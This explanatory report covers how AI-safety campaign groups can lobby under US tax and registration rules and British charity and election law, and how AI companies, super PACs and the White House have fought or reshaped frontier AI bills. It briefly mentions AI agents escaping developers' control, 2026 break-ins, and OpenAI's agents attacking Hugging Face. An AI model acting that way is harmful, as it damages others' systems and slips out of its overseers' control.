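A charity that breaks either limit owes a 25% tax on the excess, or on the larger excess if it breaks both. Suppose this one spends $100,000 on lobbying, including $70,000 on grassroots lobbying. Its total is well within the limit, but it has exceeded the grassroots limit by $21,250 and owes about $5,300.

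A charity that overspends on lobbying loses its exemption only if its lobbying over four years exceeds 150% of its combined limits for those years, or if its grassroots lobbying exceeds 150% of its combined grassroots limits. In an official example that FindLaw reproduces, a charity with combined limits of $355,000 over four years spent $420,000, or 118% of the limits, so it would keep its exemption and pay tax on the excess.

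For a small or medium-sized charity, the expenditure test is nearly always the better choice. Five per cent of $1.2 million is only $60,000, less than a third of what the scale allows. Very large charities have a harder decision because the limit is capped at $1 million, or 1% of a $100 million budget.

The expenditure test also suits groups that rely on volunteers, because it counts money, not time. If 200 unpaid volunteers each spend ten hours collecting signatures for a bill, those 2,000 hours could count against the charity under the default test but not under the expenditure test. The charity's spending on recruiting and training the volunteers and printing the petitions still counts as grassroots lobbying.

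Asking genuine members to contact their legislators counts as direct lobbying, so it does not use up the smaller grassroots limit. Asking members to recruit non-members to do the same is grassroots lobbying.

### Which briefings count as lobbying?

A charity can discuss a broad problem with a legislator without lobbying. For example, a meeting about how developers lose control of AI agents is not lobbying if nobody discusses the merits of a particular proposal. But if the legislator asks what to do and the advocate recommends sponsoring a bill, that part of the meeting is probably direct lobbying.

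**Nonpartisan analysis.** A charity may publish research that endorses a specific bill without it counting as lobbying. The research must present the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion, and the charity must not distribute it only to people on one side. The research also must not directly ask readers to contact legislators, though it may identify legislators who are undecided.

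In one eCFR example, a fact sheet on pesticides did not qualify because it reported the experiments that supported its conclusion and left out those that disputed it. An AI briefing that quoted only the researchers most worried about extinction, and concluded that a legislator should support a ban, would probably fail for the same reason.

Research can count as lobbying if a charity later uses it to lobby. Suppose a charity spends $40,000 on a balanced report about AI audits, mainly for use in a campaign, and two months later mails it to 10,000 people with a request to call their senators. The $40,000 counts as grassroots spending and uses up most of the $48,750 limit. If the charity had first sent the report to universities and newspapers on the scale normal for such research, only the cost of the later mailing and its letter would count. Costs paid more than six months before the mailing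 don't count.

**Invited testimony.** Technical advice to a legislative body or committee is not direct lobbying if the body or committee asked for it in writing. Testimony that a charity offers without being asked counts as direct lobbying if it takes a position on a bill. A letter from one member's aide is not enough, so a charity that drafts a bill it supports for an aide should normally record the work as direct lobbying. If a committee wants the help, its chair can request it in writing before the charity starts.

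**Advertising before a vote.** The IRS presumes that certain paid mass media advertisements by charities are grassroots lobbying if they run in the two weeks before a legislature or full committee votes on a highly publicised bill. The presumption applies if the advertisement takes a view on the bill's general subject and either mentions the bill or urges people to contact legislators. A charity can rebut it by showing, for example, that it regularly runs such advertisements whatever the legislature is doing.

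Charities also have to keep track of where their money comes from, because they generally cannot use federal grant or contract money for lobbying, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Regulations on Non-Profit Organizations*. Separate accounts and timesheets make it easier to prove that no federal money went to lobbying, and they would also help a group respond to a legal demand for its records.

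### Elections and 501(c)(4) groups

A 501(c)(3) charity may not support or oppose any candidate for public office, however little it spends. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* says that public forums, voter guides and registration drives are allowed if they show no bias towards a candidate. A charity could invite every candidate for governor to answer the same questions about AI, but it could not publish a guide that called candidates dangerous for opposing the RAISE Act.

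Some cases are harder to judge, such as a table showing how each legislator voted on AI bills. The IRS's *Published guidance on political campaign activity of 501(c)(3) organizations* lists a 1980 ruling on when a charity may publish voting records and a 2007 ruling that covers 21 situations. A table of all legislators published every year is much safer than one published in a single competitive district just before an election.

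The candidate ban also applies to churches, which some AI campaigns want as allies. Several churches and Christian groups sued to escape it, and the Trump administration agreed to a settlement. KETR's *Texas judge rejects push to let churches make political endorsements* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in March 2026 because he lacked authority to approve the deal. The plaintiffs appealed, with the Justice Department largely on their side, and the appeals court had not ruled when National Law Review's *U.S. Department of Justice Sides with Religious Groups in Johnson Amendment Appeal* (2026) was published. The settlement would not have helped secular AI charities.

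Advocates who want more freedom can set up a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4). It may spend any amount on lobbying that advances its purpose, and may support candidates as long as that is not its main activity. Donors generally cannot deduct their gifts, which makes money harder to raise. The group may owe tax on some of its political spending, and it cannot receive federal grants or loans if it lobbies.

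Many campaigns therefore run a charity for research and limited lobbying alongside a 501(c)(4) for the rest. The two need separate accounts, and the charity must not pay for the other group's election work. A campaign that wants to work mainly on elections needs another kind of organisation, such as a super PAC.

### When does someone have to register as a lobbyist?

The federal registration rules for lobbying Congress and senior federal officials are separate from the tax rules. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid, makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of their time for that employer or client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. An organisation that employs such a person must register within 45 days if it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter.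 For a lobbying firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income from one client. These amounts apply until 2029, when the next inflation adjustment is due, according to Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025).

The federal definition excludes grassroots and state lobbying. The time test can also produce odd results. If one employee spends 25% of her time preparing briefings but never contacts an official, and a colleague makes all the contacts but spends only 15% of his time on lobbying, neither counts as a lobbyist, so their employer does not have to register.

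The three states with frontier AI laws draw the line in different places:

| | When registration or reporting starts |
|---|---|
| California | An outside lobbyist earns $2,000 in a month for direct contact with officials, or an employee spends a third of their paid time in a month on it. A group without a lobbyist must still report if it spends $5,000 in a quarter to influence state decisions. |
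| New York | A lobbyist or organisation expects to exceed $5,000 a year in lobbying pay and expenses. |
| Illinois | Someone takes paid work to influence state decisions. The law sets no general minimum payment. |

If a charity employee earns $6,000 a month and spends one day a week talking to legislators, her lobbying costs the charity $1,200 a month, or $3,600 a quarter, assuming she has no other expenses. If she lobbied Congress, she would meet the 20% test, but the charity would be far below $16,000. In California she would be below the one-third test, and the charity would be below $5,000 a quarter. Over a year her lobbying would cost $14,400, so the charity would have to register in New York. Illinois would require registration almost immediately. States can change these figures, so a campaign should check them with the office that keeps the register before it pays anyone to lobby.

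An unpaid constituent who calls, writes to or visits a legislator on their own behalf does not have to register in Congress or in any of these three states. Volunteers may have to register if a group covers their costs. Illinois, for example, exempts unpaid people only if they receive no more than $500 a year for expenses and do not spend reportable sums on officials.

### The rules in Britain

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, sets no percentage limit on campaigning. Its guidance lets a charity campaign to change the law if that supports its charitable purposes, but campaigning cannot become its only continuing activity. A charity may not support a party or candidate. Changing the law is a political purpose, so a group founded only to get superintelligence banned would probably not qualify as a charity, though a charity that educates people about computer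 safety could support the same ban as part of its work.

The UK's register of consultant lobbyists is much narrower than the American registers. Under a 2014 act, it covers VAT-registered businesses that clients pay to contact ministers or permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants. It does not cover a campaign group's own staff, or meetings anyone holds with backbench MPs and peers. ControlAI's employees could therefore brief more than 100 parliamentarians at Westminster without registering.

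Scotland has its own, broader register, which covers paid staff who lobby members of the Scottish Parliament face to face, including by video call. It exempts unpaid people and most organisations with fewer than ten full-time staff.

Campaign groups face further rules before a general election. In 2024, a group that was not a political party had to register with the Electoral Commission before spending more than £10,000 on regulated campaigning. Spending counted if people could reasonably see it as intended to influence how others voted. A leaflet listing candidates who supported a superintelligence ban could count, but a private briefing for an MP would not.

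The regulated period covers the year before polling day. If a prime minister calls an early election, the period will have begun before anyone knew the date, and spending that looked like ordinary campaigning at the time may count as regulated spending. Groups that name politicians in public should therefore record their spending even when no election has been announced.

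## How do companies and the White House oppose or reshape these bills?

The tax code limits how much charities may lobby. It sets no limit for companies, though they cannot deduct their lobbying costs. AI companies have fought some bills and negotiated over others, and their investors and executives have spent heavily on elections. White House opposition probably stopped a bill in the Utah legislature.

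### Lobbying in Washington and London

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia each reported record federal lobbying spending for July to September 2026. Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Over nine months, Anthropic spent about $5.6 million and OpenAI about $3.8 million.

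Older technology companies spend more on lobbying. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any of them. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, and Microsoft at least $2 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the Washington watchdog group POGO, puts third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 61% on a year earlier. The three companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia reports under a tax-code definition of lobbying and the other two report under the lobbying act. That makes the companies hard to compare but does not obviously explain a $1.7 million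 difference, so the individual filings are safer to quote.

None of these totals separates out spending on frontier AI bills. Anthropic also lobbied on chip exports and data centres' electricity costs, and OpenAI on copyright. Anthropic lobbies for some rules, so Brendan Steinhauser of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO's count has no matching total for nonprofits like his, and federal filings omit much of their work, such as public education and state lobbying.

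lgonza and a co-author searched the British government's published records of ministers' meetings from October 2024 to December 2025. They counted at least 530 AI-related meetings, of which 314, or about five a week, were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Industry voices at that department outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices combined.

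The two authors have ties to ControlAI and chose what to count. They acknowledge that meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and that their count leaves out special advisers, informal contacts and MPs' own meetings. The count also doesn't show what anyone asked for. A meeting with Google, for example, may have been about a new data centre and not binding rules. The count is reasonable evidence that ministers hear far more from industry, but not that industry talked them out of a law.

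### Trading support for amendments

A company that can't stop a bill may offer to support it, or at least to stop fighting it, in return for changes. Anthropic did this with California's SB 1047. In July 2024 it sent legislators a list of proposed amendments, and Senator Wiener adopted several of them the next month. He removed a proposed new regulator and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm. Anthropic then gave the bill lukewarm support. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter, arguing that Congress should set the rules.

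Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, so Wiener had weakened it without getting a law in return. A sponsor can reduce this risk by asking for a public endorsement before changing the text.

OpenAI tried to influence SB 53 by asking Newsom in August 2025 to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a testing agreement with the federal government. The final law allows a federal substitute only for incident reports. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic bargained in private for months, then both testified for the compromise.

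### OpenAI's legal demands on its critics

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who was trying to stop OpenAI from becoming a more conventional company.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that sponsored SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena from OpenAI at home one evening in August. The subpoena covered his messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, including material about SB 53. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case to intimidate supporters of the bill while the legislature was still considering it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had demanded details of all his organisation's funders. Both groups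 denied taking money from Musk.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind its critics. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether Musk, its opponent in court, was funding Encode. But a much narrower demand would have been enough, and messages about a state bill have little to do with his lawsuit. The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, but responding to them took small organisations time and legal help. Some groups may also have become more cautious about criticising a large company, though that effect would be very hard to measure.

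### The White House and the Utah bill

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who once worked at Google, introduced HB 286 in the Utah House in 2026. It covered developers of the same size as the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would have had to:

- publish a safety plan;
- publish a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors might use;
- report safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

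Whistleblowers could have sued over retaliation, and fines would have stopped at $1 million. A House committee approved the bill unanimously.

On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state AI bill it called "unfixable". UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the one-page statement gave no legal grounds. Michael McKell, the bill's Republican Senate sponsor, said the White House had national security concerns but did not explain them when asked, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Federal officials had already privately urged Fiefia to drop the bill, according to PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026).

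The opposition was awkward for the administration. Trump wanted Congress to override state laws, but his December 2025 order had exempted those on child safety. However, HB 286 combined child protection with frontier safety duties, and the exemption did not clearly cover those duties.

Accounts differ on how the bill ended. Broadband Breakfast and PYMNTS report that it died in the Senate. UPR, a Utah public radio station, describes a debate on the House floor, after which the Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to set the bill aside. It never got a final vote. UPR's version is more likely, because Mondaq's *White House AI Policy Update* also says the bill was waiting for a House vote after the White House objected. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill, which he may have done after the House set it aside.

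The White House could not legally block the bill, and Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, publicly defended the state's right to regulate. But Republican leaders controlled the House calendar, and Speaker Mike Schultz said after the bill stalled that he understood the administration's concerns. The committee had approved the bill unanimously, so it would probably have reached a floor vote without pressure from the White House. It is less certain that it would have passed both chambers, because no roll call exists and companies may also have been lobbying against it.

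The episode did Fiefia no visible harm. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though voters may have had many reasons besides AI. He plans to bring the bill back in the 2027 session, and Keith reports that Utah lawmakers are now also considering mandatory audits. Gehrke (2026), in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*, reports that by September Cox was asking Congress for mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protection, two of the main ideas in HB 286.

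The White House has also offered companies an alternative to legislation. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised in a White House accord to adopt internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no fine for breaking it. Lobbyists can now tell legislators that the companies have already agreed to audits.

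### Money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Two networks of super PACs dominated AI-related election spending in 2026.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another major donor. The group launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished the campaign with just over $20 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its advocacy arm announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a national AI law.

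Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, which wants stricter safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also gave an associated nonprofit millions of dollars, including a $20 million donation, on the condition that none of it go towards elections. This condition limits election spending less than it seems to, because a nonprofit that receives $20 million for other work can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

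Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. Stan cites a tracker with a lower total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Public First's figure may include spending that the tracker does not count.

Meta set up separate committees for state races and had committed $65 million to them by February 2026, the New York Times reported. The congressional totals exclude that money, though state legislators wrote all the frontier AI laws passed so far.

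The table draws on Stan, NDTV Profit, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026), and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

| Race | Who spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him | Bores came second |
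| South Carolina, US Senate | Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| California, US House | Public First, $3 million to a committee backing Scott Wiener | Wiener won |
| North Carolina, Democratic House primary | A Public First super PAC, over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| Montana general election | Leading the Future's Republican arm, $590,428 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |

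Bores had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, so Leading the Future presumably wanted to show other legislators that backing such a law could hurt them politically. Some of its ads attacked his past work for the data company Palantir rather than his AI record. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the money did not replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent.

After the victory, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, NDTV Profit reports. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

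### Did the election spending work?

Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 (85%) had won at the time of Bloomberg's count, with two of its races still uncalled. Ten of the 17 candidates that Public First backed won (59%). Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate is not evidence that it spent its money better.

Suppose that 40 of the network's 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its money, and the other eight each had a 50% chance. On average, 38 of the first group and four of the second would win without help, one more in total than actually won. A group can therefore raise its win rate by choosing favourites. Losses are just as hard to interpret, since Public First may have improved Bores's result without getting him elected.

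To measure the effect of the spending, researchers would need to know how the same candidates would have done without it. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on whom people voted for in general elections. They found more evidence of an effect in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. This gives some support to Leading the Future's decision to spend mostly on primaries, but it does not show that the network's advertisements changed any result.

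Spending on a safe seat is unlikely to change who wins, but it may please a future member of Congress. Although a super PAC can't give to a candidate, the candidate knows who paid for the advertisements. In Kalla and Broockman's 2016 experiment, donors got meetings with senior congressional officials far more often than other constituents did, which suggests that such help may buy access. The experiment measured access, not votes, and it involved local donors rather than an industry with millions to spend.

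Candidates who receive help from Leading the Future do not always share its donors' views. The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. But opponents of regulation need fewer allies than supporters do. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, pointed out that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 reluctant senators can stop one.

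### Are the industry's objections right?

Complying with these laws has fixed costs, which weigh most on companies just above the revenue threshold. If a framework, an audit and the staff to manage them cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but only 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion. The larger company can hardly call this a serious burden, but the smaller one has a better case, especially if it is losing money. Illinois's first yearly audits aren't due until after 2027, so nobody knows the real cost. A legislature could phase in the duties above the threshold instead of imposing them all at once.

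Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA said lawmakers should first define what an AI audit measures and against which standards, Keith reports. He suggested using established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. This is the industry's best objection, because without agreed standards, two auditors could look at the same safety framework and reach opposite conclusions about whether the company had followed it.

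But standards often develop after the law creates a demand for them. American securities laws began requiring audited accounts in the 1930s, and the accounting profession didn't adopt general auditing standards until 1948. Illinois's audit is also narrower than Schruers implies, because it checks compliance, not safety. Requiring auditors to publish their methods would help in the meantime. If the federal government or California later requires auditors to judge whether a model is safe, his objection will be much stronger.

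A startup that modifies a very large open model might count as a frontier developer, but even then it would have only the lighter duties and face no fine for failing to publish or report. A clearer definition of "frontier developer" would settle whether it counts. The worry about smaller firms applies more to laws on uses of AI, such as Colorado's original act, which covered small employers and landlords as well as large companies.

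No frontier model has caused mass deaths, and opponents argue that legislators are writing rules for disasters that may never happen. Supporters can point to the 2026 break-ins as evidence that developers lose control of their agents, though those attacks injured nobody. Critics can fairly add that the laws focused on extreme disasters and left many real break-ins outside the definition of a reportable incident, but this supports lowering the reporting threshold rather than having no law.

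David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, has warned that state AI laws raise constitutional free speech concerns, according to PYMNTS. Courts usually let governments require companies to disclose plain facts, but in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech. An AI company could try the same argument against being required to explain its views on catastrophic risk. A requirement to report that an incident happened should be much easier to defend.

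### Do companies back mild laws to avoid strict ones?

Some supporters of regulation worry more about companies that support these laws than about companies that oppose them. A company that would prefer no law may back a mild one if it expects a strict one otherwise. Once the mild law passes, the company can tell legislators that the problem has been dealt with and ask Congress to stop the states from going further.

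OpenAI's record gives this suspicion some support. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It later backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from many lawsuits, then endorsed the compromise. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. The change could be a response to growing danger, since OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, or to the prospect of stricter state laws.

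Anthropic also wants a national standard, but Amodei publicly opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state laws in 2025, which included no federal rules to replace them. The company supported an Illinois bill that would have made developers liable for some harm to children, which could have cost it money. But Anthropic also gains from rules that match what it already does, because rivals that have done less must spend more to catch up.

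The timing counts against the simplest version of the charge. In California, Newsom vetoed the strict bill, SB 1047, before any large developer endorsed the milder SB 53, so their support for SB 53 did not stop SB 1047. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that lawmakers in other states also returned with narrower bills after governors vetoed or derailed wide-ranging ones. But some of those governors were responding to industry lobbying, so companies may have influenced both the defeat of the broad bills and the content of the narrower ones.

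Newsom's November proposals show that mild laws have not ended the argument so far. The greater danger is a national law that prevents states from adopting anything stricter. Advocates can test a company's support by asking whether it would accept a federal law that left stricter state rules in force, and whether it will testify for Newsom's proposals when a legislator introduces them.
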